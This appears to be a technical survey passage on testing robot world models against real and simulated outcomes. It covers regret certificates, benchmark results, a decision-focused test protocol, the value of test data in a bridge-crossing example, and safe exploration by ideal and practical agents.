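regret ≤ ε · D + (predicted value of the best action − predicted value of the planner's choice)

Here ε is the model's error in comparing actions, averaged over data from the behaviour policy. D is the difference between the ideal planner's importance weights and the actual planner's, so it is large if the two planners disagree about actions that are rare in the data. The term in brackets matters mainly when designers constrain a planner to stay close to past behaviour, because the term is never positive for a planner that always takes the action with the highest prediction.

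Nobody knows the ideal planner in advance, so the certificate compares the actual planner with each fixed action b:

certificate = predicted gain over b − ε · D_b

Suppose the model predicts a value of 6 for the side road and 5 for the main road, and its error ε is 0.2. If the dispatcher took the side road on 10% of trips and the main road on the rest, D_b is √(1/0.1 + 1/0.9), or about 3.3. The certificate is the predicted gain minus εD_b, which is 1 − 0.67 = 0.33, so the side road passes. If the dispatcher took the side road on only 1% of trips, D_b is about 10 and the certificate is about −1, so the side road fails. With no side-road trips, D_b is infinite, and no predicted gain is large enough to pass.

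CURE, short for "Certify, Upweight, Rollout, Explore", uses the certificate to choose a remedy. It tests an ordinary model, a version trained with extra weight on rare actions, and a version trained further on the actions the planner ranks highest. If none passes because promising actions lack support, CURE collects recordings of those actions. If several pass, it keeps the one with the largest margin. When the leading actions are too close to tell apart, it simulates more rollouts.

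On a simulated task of pushing blocks across a table, the certificate approved 22% of decisions. Their average regret was 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the rest. Kim and colleagues then selected the 22% of decisions whose videos scored best on a standard measure of image accuracy. These decisions were worse than the rest, with a regret of 0.49 compared with 0.26. The ordinary model's videos were also more realistic overall than CURE's (22 against 80 on a scale where lower is better), but its regret was 3.1 times as high.

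Kim and colleagues varied how often the behaviour policy departed from its default action. In the table, the share of certified decisions is for the tabletop task, and the regrets are averages over four sets of tasks.

| Recordings with a non-default action | Decisions certified | Regret, ordinary model | Regret, CURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 37% | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| 5% | 25% | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| 0.5% | 4% | 0.69 | 0.39 |

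Most of the improvement in the last row came from 300 new recordings. Without them, CURE's regret was about 0.6. On the tabletop task at that level of support, all three training methods had a regret of 0.72 or 0.73, and comparing more candidate actions did not help. An ensemble of ten models that scored actions pessimistically had a regret of 0.43 on the same data, fairly close to CURE's.

Where support is missing, the certificate can only withhold approval. The version for single decisions also compares the planner's choice only with actions the data cover, so it could approve the long road even if a sound bridge would be better. Like importance weighting, it assumes that nothing unrecorded influenced the logged choices, so it would not detect the dispatcher's use of the wind.

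### Replaying real robot runs

A direct test compares a model's predictions with what happened. In *WorldOracle*, Duan, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave seven world models the starting views and recorded actions of real runs, then compared the resulting videos with the real ones. The 335 runs show human hands and two kinds of robot picking fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and pulling drawers. In the runs that people operated, about 40% of attempts fail, so a model that always predicts success does badly.

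All seven models followed the arm much better than the objects it touched. On one robot, during the first 30 seconds, IRASim scored 78.8 out of 100 for the arm's position and 29.1 for the objects', while NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 and 45.4. This is probably because the commands largely determine where the arm goes, while an object's motion also depends on contact, weight and friction. One model tracked the arm well as it closed a set of drawers, but its prediction showed one drawer still open.

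The next table gives the results for that robot over the first 30 seconds and over whole runs of about two minutes. The overall score combines the physical outcome, the positions of the arm and objects, and the appearance of the area where they meet.

| Model | Overall, 30 seconds | Overall, whole run | Physical outcome, 30 seconds | Physical outcome, whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 73.9 | 63.3 | 72.5 | 60.3 |
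| Cosmos 3 | 54.0 | 26.6 | 53.1 | 33.4 |
| DreamDojo | 50.6 | 27.1 | 53.3 | 38.0 |
| Ctrl-World | 49.6 | 30.4 | 51.2 | 38.3 |
| IRASim | 49.2 | 35.0 | 55.6 | 42.1 |

GE-Sim 2.0 ranks first at both lengths, but the overall ranking of the other four models is exactly reversed over whole runs. A short test would therefore pick the wrong one of those four for a long task. Duan and colleagues caution that the models differ in training and design, so the scores don't show which design choice caused the differences in score.

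Simulators allow similar tests where real runs are impractical. In *WMEVAL*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran matched actions in world models and in the Unity game engine. In one scene, an object rolls, hits a beam and sets off falling dominoes. Google's Project Genie preserved the full chain of events in only 3 of 15 runs.

### Predicting which policies succeed

People who evaluate robot policies often want a success rate more than a video. *DreamTrue* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether world models could provide that rate. Four policies made 240 attempts in total at three two-armed tasks in a conventional simulator, under easy and hard visual conditions. Two world models then generated videos from the starting views and actions of each attempt. People judged from these videos whether the task had succeeded, without knowing which world model had produced them.

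| Result | Ctrl-World | DreamTrue |
|---|---|---|
| Invented successes, out of 144 failures | 26 | 12 |
| Missed successes, out of 96 successes | 13 | 11 |
| Error in the overall success rate | +5.42 points | +0.42 points |
| Average error in the 24 separate success rates | 12.92 points | 7.08 points |
| Rank correlation with the simulator | 0.850 | 0.937 |

DreamTrue counted 12 failed attempts as successes and 11 successful ones as failures. These 23 errors almost cancel, so its estimate of the overall success rate is nearly exact. The success rates for the 24 combinations of task, policy and difficulty reveal more of the errors, but each is based on only ten attempts.

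The rank correlation of 0.937 may overstate how well a model ranks policies. It is calculated over all 24 combinations at once, so a model can score well by predicting which tasks are hard, even if it confuses the policies within a task. The policies also never acted on the generated images, because the world models only replayed actions from the simulator. The test compared predictions with outcomes in the simulator, so the results do not show how well either model would predict real robots.

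In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran a harder test in which the policy sees the generated image, chooses its next action and receives another generated image. They compared seven world models with the same simulator, using five policies on each of 20 tasks. Within a task, the best model's predicted success rates had an average correlation of 0.597 with the true ones. The other models ranged from −0.307 to 0.260, while a second run of the simulator reached 0.942. Ctrl-World's correlation was 0.173, compared with a corresponding linear correlation of 0.860 in the tests by Li and colleagues. The feedback loop and the comparison within tasks may both have contributed to the drop.

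The models also misrepresented how policies fail. Zhang and colleagues divided failures into planning errors, such as reaching for the wrong object, and execution errors, such as dropping the right one. The models' predicted failure frequencies were off by 16 to 34 percentage points on average, whereas two runs of the simulator differed by 6. In a task of ordering blocks by size, one policy failed while grasping the small block in 66% of attempts and while placing it in 16%. The DreamDojo model predicted 6% and 46%, which would lead an engineer relying on it to work on placing rather than grasping.

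Small changes to a scene can make a successful policy fail. Zhang and colleagues selected 60 pairs of similar scenes with very different true success rates, and the models understated the difference in 95.2% of comparisons. In one pair, turning a bottle by 20 degrees reduced a policy's success rate from 100% to 0%. Four models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and two predicted a fall of only 20 percentage points. A company that used such a model to find safe operating conditions would set the limits too wide.

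### Realism, success rates and rankings

These tests measure whether a model produces realistic output, predicts success rates accurately, or ranks policies correctly. Meeting one of these standards does not ensure that a model meets the others. The results of Kim and colleagues show that a model with realistic output can still lead to poor decisions. A hypothetical example shows how a model can meet one of the other two standards but not both.

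| Policy | True success rate | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 50% | 74% |
| B | 70% | 40% | 76% |
| C | 60% | 30% | 60% |

Model X is wrong by 30 points every time but ranks the three policies correctly, so it is better for choosing among them. Model Y wrongly picks B over A, but it is off by only 4 points on average, so it is better for deciding whether C meets a required success rate of 50%.

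| Decision | What the model must get right |
|---|---|
| Make footage for people to watch | Realistic appearance |
| Choose which of several policies to try first | The ranking of those policies |
| Let a planner search for the best action | The ranking of all the actions it may consider |
| Replace a policy whose real results are known | The new policy's success rate, to within its lead over the old one |
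| Deploy only if failures stay below a limit | The success rate near that limit |
| Repair a weak policy | The kind of failure and the point where it occurs |

A model has to meet a much higher standard for a search than for a choice among three policies, because a search tends to find actions the model overrates. The bridge is closer to the fourth row. The company already knows that the road is worth 5, so for a single trip it only needs to know whether crossing is worth more than that on average. A prediction of 7 leads to the right choice if the true value is 8, while a prediction of 5.5 leads to the wrong one if the true value is 4, although its error is only slightly larger.

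### A test protocol

The following steps are in order. The criteria for failure come before the tests because people who have seen the results can easily find reasons to accept them.

1. Choose the decision. "Is the model good?" has no definite answer, but "Should all parcels under 10 kg go over the bridge from May to September?" does. The decision determines which standard applies and what the alternative is. Here the alternative is the long road, worth 5 per trip.

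2. List the actions the new policy would take that the data lack. Counts and coverage measures help to find them. Put the actions that contribute most to the predicted gain at the top. A random sample of unfamiliar actions is a poor substitute, because the planner selects the ones that the model rates unusually highly.

3. Fix in advance what would count as failure, and how many trials to run. Suppose each crossing carries its own risk of collapse, and a collapse costs only that trip's reward. Crossing then beats the road if the bridge holds more than 5/8 of the time. If it held exactly 5/8 of the time, seven successes in a row would have a probability of about 4%, so seven are reasonable evidence that crossing pays. If the company instead requires that no more than 1% of crossings fail, it needs 299 successes in a row for similar confidence. Record the model's predictions at this stage too.

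4. Test the listed actions on the real system or in a trusted simulator. Start where a failure does least harm, for example by pulling a weighted cart across the bridge before sending a robot. A simulator deserves trust only for outcomes that someone has checked against reality. If its programmer simply assumed that the bridge was strong, testing in it adds nothing. Repeat some trials under the same conditions, as Zhang and colleagues did with their simulator, to measure how much results vary by chance.

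5. Compare the rankings. Check whether the model orders the tested policies as the real results do, separately for each task or set of conditions. Close contests need many trials. With ten runs each, the difference between policies that succeed 70% and 60% of the time has a standard error of about 21 points, so the real results themselves may come out in the wrong order. It takes about 180 runs each to reduce the standard error to 5 points. If the decision also depends on a success rate, compare the predicted rates with the measured ones.

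A pass applies only to the model, policy and conditions that the company tested. If engineers retrain the model on the test results, they need new trials to evaluate it, because the old ones are now training data. The new policy may also exploit different errors, so they have to return to step 2 and make a new list.

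## Collecting the missing data

To find out whether the untried bridge will hold, the company needs evidence that is not in the log, such as a crossing, an inspection or someone else's records. A better network or a heavier penalty cannot provide it. Collecting this evidence costs money and can be dangerous, so the company has to work out what it is worth.

### The value of one test crossing

Suppose p, the probability that the bridge holds, is 0.5, and the robot has a single delivery to make after the test. Without the test, it should take the road, worth 5, because crossing averages only 4. With the result, it crosses for 8 if the bridge held and takes the road for 5 if not, which averages 6.5. The test is therefore worth up to 1.5. For any p,

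value of a test = 8p + 5(1 − p) − max(5, 8p)

This comes to 0.3 at p = 0.1 and 0.5 at p = 0.9. It peaks at 1.875 when p is 5/8, where the two routes look equally good.

A test has value only if some result would change the decision. The table adds two more untried routes, each with two equally likely rewards, and treats each route as the only alternative to the road.

| Untried route | Possible rewards | Standard deviation | Best average without a test | Average with a test | Value of the test |
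|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 0 or 8 | 4 | 5 | 6.5 | 1.5 |
| Canal path | −5 or 4 | 4.5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Alley | 4 or 7 | 1.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 0.5 |

The canal path is the most uncertain route, but the robot would avoid it whatever the test showed. Programs that collect data automatically often choose tests by uncertainty alone, because it is easy to compute, so they would test the canal path first. A simple correction is to exclude from testing every action whose best plausible outcome is worse than the current choice.

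Inconclusive tests are worth less. Suppose an inspector gives the right verdict 80% of the time. At p = 0.5, a favourable report raises p to 0.8 and makes crossing worth 6.4. The average value with a report is then 5.7, so the inspection is worth 0.7. At p = 0.1, a favourable report triples p to about 0.31, but the robot would still take the road, so the inspection is worth nothing.

### Four sources of evidence

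| Source | What it can show about the bridge | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Trial on the real system | Whether this bridge holds this robot | A failure does real damage |
| Trusted simulator | How the robot would move on a bridge of known strength | Someone has to supply the strength |
| Data from other actors | Whether the bridge holds their vehicles | Their vehicles, or the days they chose, may differ |
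| Human judgement of imagined outcomes | Whether a predicted motion looks possible | A crossing and a collapse both look possible |

The company should usually start by checking whether other people have already collected the data. If a postal van heavier than the robot makes the same crossing every day, a test crossing would add little information. Records of lighter traffic, such as bicycles, would help much less. A simulator is most useful when the physics is well known but the robot's own actions are untried, as when a gripper closes too early.

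### When a collapse destroys the robot

If a robot will make ten trips and could survive a collapse, it should try the bridge when p is above 1/7. If a collapse would destroy it, the threshold is 0.625, the same as for a single trip, because a destroyed robot cannot use what it has learned. Waiting until the last trip to cross does not lower this threshold, since the expected total is then 45 + 8p, which exceeds the 50 from always taking the road only when p is above 0.625.

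This makes a test with a weighted cart much more valuable. At p = 0.5, a conclusive cart test before the ten trips raises the average to 65. A robot that would survive a collapse can average 62.5 without the cart by trying the bridge itself, so the cart adds only 2.5. A robot that would be destroyed can average at most 50 without the cart, so the cart adds 15.

A fleet may be able to absorb a loss that would be final for a single robot. Suppose the company has ten robots with ten trips each and sends one over the bridge before the others start. If the bridge holds, the fleet earns 800. If it collapses, the other nine robots still earn 450 by road. Ignoring the price of a robot, the trial has higher expected earnings than the 500 from sending every robot by road when p, the probability that the bridge holds, is above 1/7.

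### How much an ideal agent explores

AIXI, the ideal universal agent, weighs the value of information. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that it explores only where it expects the result to be useful and stops once it is sufficiently certain. No other agent achieves a higher average reward across environments weighted by AIXI's prior, but AIXI may stop exploring too soon for the environment it is in.

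An agent is asymptotically optimal if the gap between its value and the best value still available to it shrinks to zero. The weak version requires only that the gap's average over time shrink to zero. Hutter conjectured that AIXI meets the weak version in every computable environment, but Laurent Orseau proved that it does not. According to *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011), the key idea of Orseau's proof is that AIXI eventually stops exploring. The paper also shows that no computable agent can be asymptotically optimal in every computable environment.

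Adding exploration can fix the problem. In the version of Thompson sampling that Leike analyses, the agent draws one environment at random from its current beliefs, acts optimally for that environment over its planning horizon, and then draws again. A robot that gives the bridge a 10% chance of holding will draw an environment in which the bridge holds in one round out of ten, on average, and will then cross. The chance that it has not crossed after 44 rounds is about 1%. AIXI with the same belief and γ = 0.9 would stay on the road forever. Thompson sampling also overcomes the dogmatic prior, because the agent sometimes draws an environment in which leaving its usual policy is harmless.

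But the robot draws a model in which the bridge is sound just as often when a collapse would destroy the robot. It then crosses, and by its own estimate it is destroyed nine times out of ten. Leike and Hutter make a similar objection to BayesExp, an agent that explores whenever it expects to learn enough. To be asymptotically optimal, BayesExp has to take actions that it predicts are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

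Asymptotic optimality does not penalise such disasters, because it compares the agent only with what is still possible from its present position. *AIXIjs* (2017) points out that every policy is asymptotically optimal once the agent is in an inescapable trap, since no other policy would do better there. Leike shows that if the environment always allows recovery and the discounting meets some minor conditions, asymptotic optimality implies that the average reward lost per step shrinks to zero. No agent can guarantee this in general when the environment may contain traps.

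Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove a stronger result. They assume that no sequence of actions earns nearly the maximum reward forever. An asymptotically optimal agent must then keep trying everything, so it eventually causes any event that it repeatedly has a chance of causing. If that event is its own destruction, the agent either destroys itself or loses the ability to do so. If each attempt at an action carries an independent 1% risk of destruction, the agent has about a 5% chance of surviving 300 attempts.

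Their alternative, Mentee, leaves exploration to a mentor. The more information it expects to gain, the more likely it is to let the mentor act. Like Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, it eventually does at least as well as the mentor. Exploration is still dangerous if the mentor doesn't know which actions are survivable.

### Exploring where the robot can recover

RECON, which Chen and colleagues published in September 2026, applies a similar idea to simulated robots that imitate an expert. A cautious main policy does the task, while a second policy, the explorer, collects data. The explorer's reward includes

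uncertainty × recoverability

so an uncertain situation earns it little if the main policy could not recover from it. To estimate recoverability, the program starts from the end of an imagined exploration and runs the main policy in the world model for five steps. It then checks whether the last three steps come to resemble competent behaviour again. In a 500-step episode, the explorer controls the robot for fifteen bursts of ten steps.

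Chen and colleagues compared RECON with a method whose cautious policy collects its own data. They tested the main policies on eight tasks under three kinds of disturbance absent from training: noisy actions, delays, and a category that included both sudden pushes and changed physics. RECON did better in 19 of the 24 combinations of task and disturbance, equally well in one, and worse in four. With delayed actions, RECON's success rate on a maze task was 100%, compared with 30% for the other method. With pushes and changed physics, its success rate at hammering a nail was 4%, compared with 10%. When the explorer sought uncertainty without considering recoverability, later performance was worse, most clearly on the maze and a running task.

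These gains suggest that practice near the expert's path prepares a robot for some disturbances it has not encountered. But RECON estimates recoverability inside the learned model. If the model wrongly predicts that the bridge will hold, the far side looks recoverable and the explorer may cross. On a real robot, the recovery check therefore needs independent evidence before anyone relies on it for safety.

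### Training world models on failures

Robot demonstrations mostly show success, so a model trained on them has little evidence about failure. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a released model on the official data for a set of simulated tabletop tasks. The model still rated 80% of verified failures above 0.5 on a scale where high values mean success. Their fix, CureWM, published in October, deliberately produces failures.

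1. Take a successful demonstration and keep its actions up to a chosen moment.
2. Alter the later actions by varying amounts, for example by loosening the grip, releasing early or tilting the wrist.
3. Carry out the altered sequence in simulation or on a real arm, and record whether it succeeds.
4. Train the model further on the failures, the altered sequences that still succeeded and the original data.

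Adding 242 failures and 580 successes to 2,000 existing recordings cut the share of overrated failures from 80% to 30%. Across four separately trained models, this share averaged 38%. The probability that a success ranked above a failure rose from 0.50 (chance) to 0.74. The model also became somewhat too pessimistic, rating 38% of successes as failures, up from 31%. On a real robot arm moving a cup, the number of failures whose predicted outcome looked more like success fell from 27 to 10 out of 30.

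Carrying out the altered actions was important because some of them still succeeded. When Xu and colleagues labelled every altered sequence a failure, including those that had succeeded, the average difference in value between successes and failures fell from 0.28 to 0.10. The source of the failures also mattered. With 140 failures from each, altered demonstrations gave a difference of 0.124, while running an existing policy gave 0.014. An altered demonstration shares its opening actions with a success, which may make the cause of failure easier to learn, but the two sets also differed in the type and timing of the failures.

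The main test used the same types of alteration as the training data, so Xu and colleagues also left out one type at a time and trained two models for each omitted type. The table pools their two test sets.

| Type left out of the new data | Test failures | Rated above 0.5, released model | Rated above 0.5, two repaired models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose grip | 56 | 71% | 36% and 29% |
| Early release | 67 | 72% | 33% and 40% |
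| Oscillation on contact | 32 | 72% | 56% and 63% |
| Tilted wrist | 57 | 68% | 72% and 72% |

The repair carried over well to a loose grip and early release, perhaps because both end with a dropped object, but it made predictions for a tilted wrist slightly worse. Repairing the model on cups did not help it with cubes. Better predictions also did not lead to better control. Average task success was 96.6%, compared with 96.8% without the new failures, and in a kitchen simulator one repaired model opened a drawer in 17 of 30 attempts, down from 28.

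Zhao, Liu and colleagues produced failures on a much larger scale in *Beyond the Happy Path* (November 2026). They simulated 62,000 attempts to grasp objects, shifting or rotating the gripper or changing when it closed. About 13,600 of these attempts involved failures. Because the simulator records exactly where everything is, they could also train models to focus on the object and track points on its surface.

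Before this training, five well-known models hardly predicted how objects move. The best model's error was only 10.4% lower than that of a frozen copy of the first frame, and two models did worse than the frozen copy. The training reduced the object error of NVIDIA's Cosmos3 Nano by 28.2%, and by 35.0% for objects absent from the new data. Most of the gain came from the recordings, which reduced the error by 24.9% without the extra training signals. However, DreamDojo's object error rose from 9.6 to 11.6 pixels with more data, although its predictions of the gripper improved.

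In smaller experiments, Zhao and colleagues left shifts, rotations or changes in timing out of the training data. The object error on the missing type was no higher than after training on all three types, but the gripper error was 6–13% higher. Transfer between different kinds of contact was less consistent. For failed grasps with a closed gripper, the error was 12.8 pixels after training only on successful holding. Replacing half of that data with open-gripper failures reduced the error to 11.8 pixels, while using closed-gripper failures instead reduced it to 10.5.

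The simulated failures also improved predictions of real videos, but Zhao and colleagues measured only the image accuracy of those predictions and left robot control to future work. Both studies support collecting the failures that matter to a decision, since data on one kind of failure may or may not improve predictions of another.

### Asking which imagined outcome is realistic

People can spot some errors without any new trial. RENEW, which Bhamidipaty and colleagues published in July 2026, asks which of two imagined steps is more realistic and adjusts the world model to match the answer. If the model gives outcomes A and B the probabilities P(A) and P(B), it predicts that a person will prefer A with probability

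P(A) / ( P(A) + P(B) )

Suppose a model gives probability 0.6 to a robot passing through a wall and 0.3 to it stopping there. It then predicts that people comparing the two outcomes will choose passing through two times out of three. When someone chooses stopping, training makes that outcome more probable. People have to be asked which outcome is more realistic, not which is more successful at the task.

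RENEW most often queries situations where an ensemble's predictions disagree. In ten-by-ten mazes, 1,600 answers raised the share of correctly predicted moves from 87.6% to 97.2%, compared with 93.2% when the questions were chosen at random. Learning a model from answers alone took about a million answers to match a thousand real transitions. In all these tests, a program that knew the true rules supplied the answers, so human mistakes could make the method less effective. The accuracy figures combine all moves, so they don't show whether correcting one type of error helps with another.

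In the bridge example, the reliability of a person's answer depends on their evidence about the bridge. A passer-by can reject a video of the robot floating over the river, but cannot tell whether the bridge is sound or weak. An engineer who has examined the supports might be able to, but then asking the engineer for p directly is simpler.

### When to stop, and what to do without a test

Collection should stop when no feasible set of tests could change the decision. If the bridge either always holds or always collapses, one crossing is enough to reach that point. If each crossing carries its own risk, the robot has to consider the value of several tests together. Suppose all success rates are equally likely at first and three crossings succeed, so the estimated chance that the next one succeeds is 4/5. One failure would lower the estimate to 4/6, which is still above the 5/8 threshold for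 choosing the bridge, so one more test cannot change the route. Two failures in a row would lower it to 4/7, and the robot would return to the road.

The probability of two such failures is 1/15, so a pair of further tests is worth about 0.03 per later trip. Assuming the company would not change the route in response to later failures, the pair is worth about 29 over a thousand trips but only 0.3 over ten. After three successes, there is still about a 15% chance that the true success rate is below 5/8, so a company that needs stronger assurance should continue testing.

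If a full test is too dangerous, a smaller one may be possible. The company could pull carts of increasing weight across the bridge, or secure the robot with a cable. It could also change the plan so that a failure does less harm, for example by sending light parcels first. What was safe to try will still differ from what the robot will eventually do, and an engineer has to justify extrapolating from one to the other.

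When no informative test is possible, the decision depends on a stated probability and the harm from being wrong. If a collapse carries a penalty of L in addition to the lost delivery, crossing has a higher expected return than the road only when p is above (5 + L)/(8 + L). With L = 1,000, the threshold is 99.7%. The robot should take the road unless someone can defend a probability that high with evidence from outside the logs.
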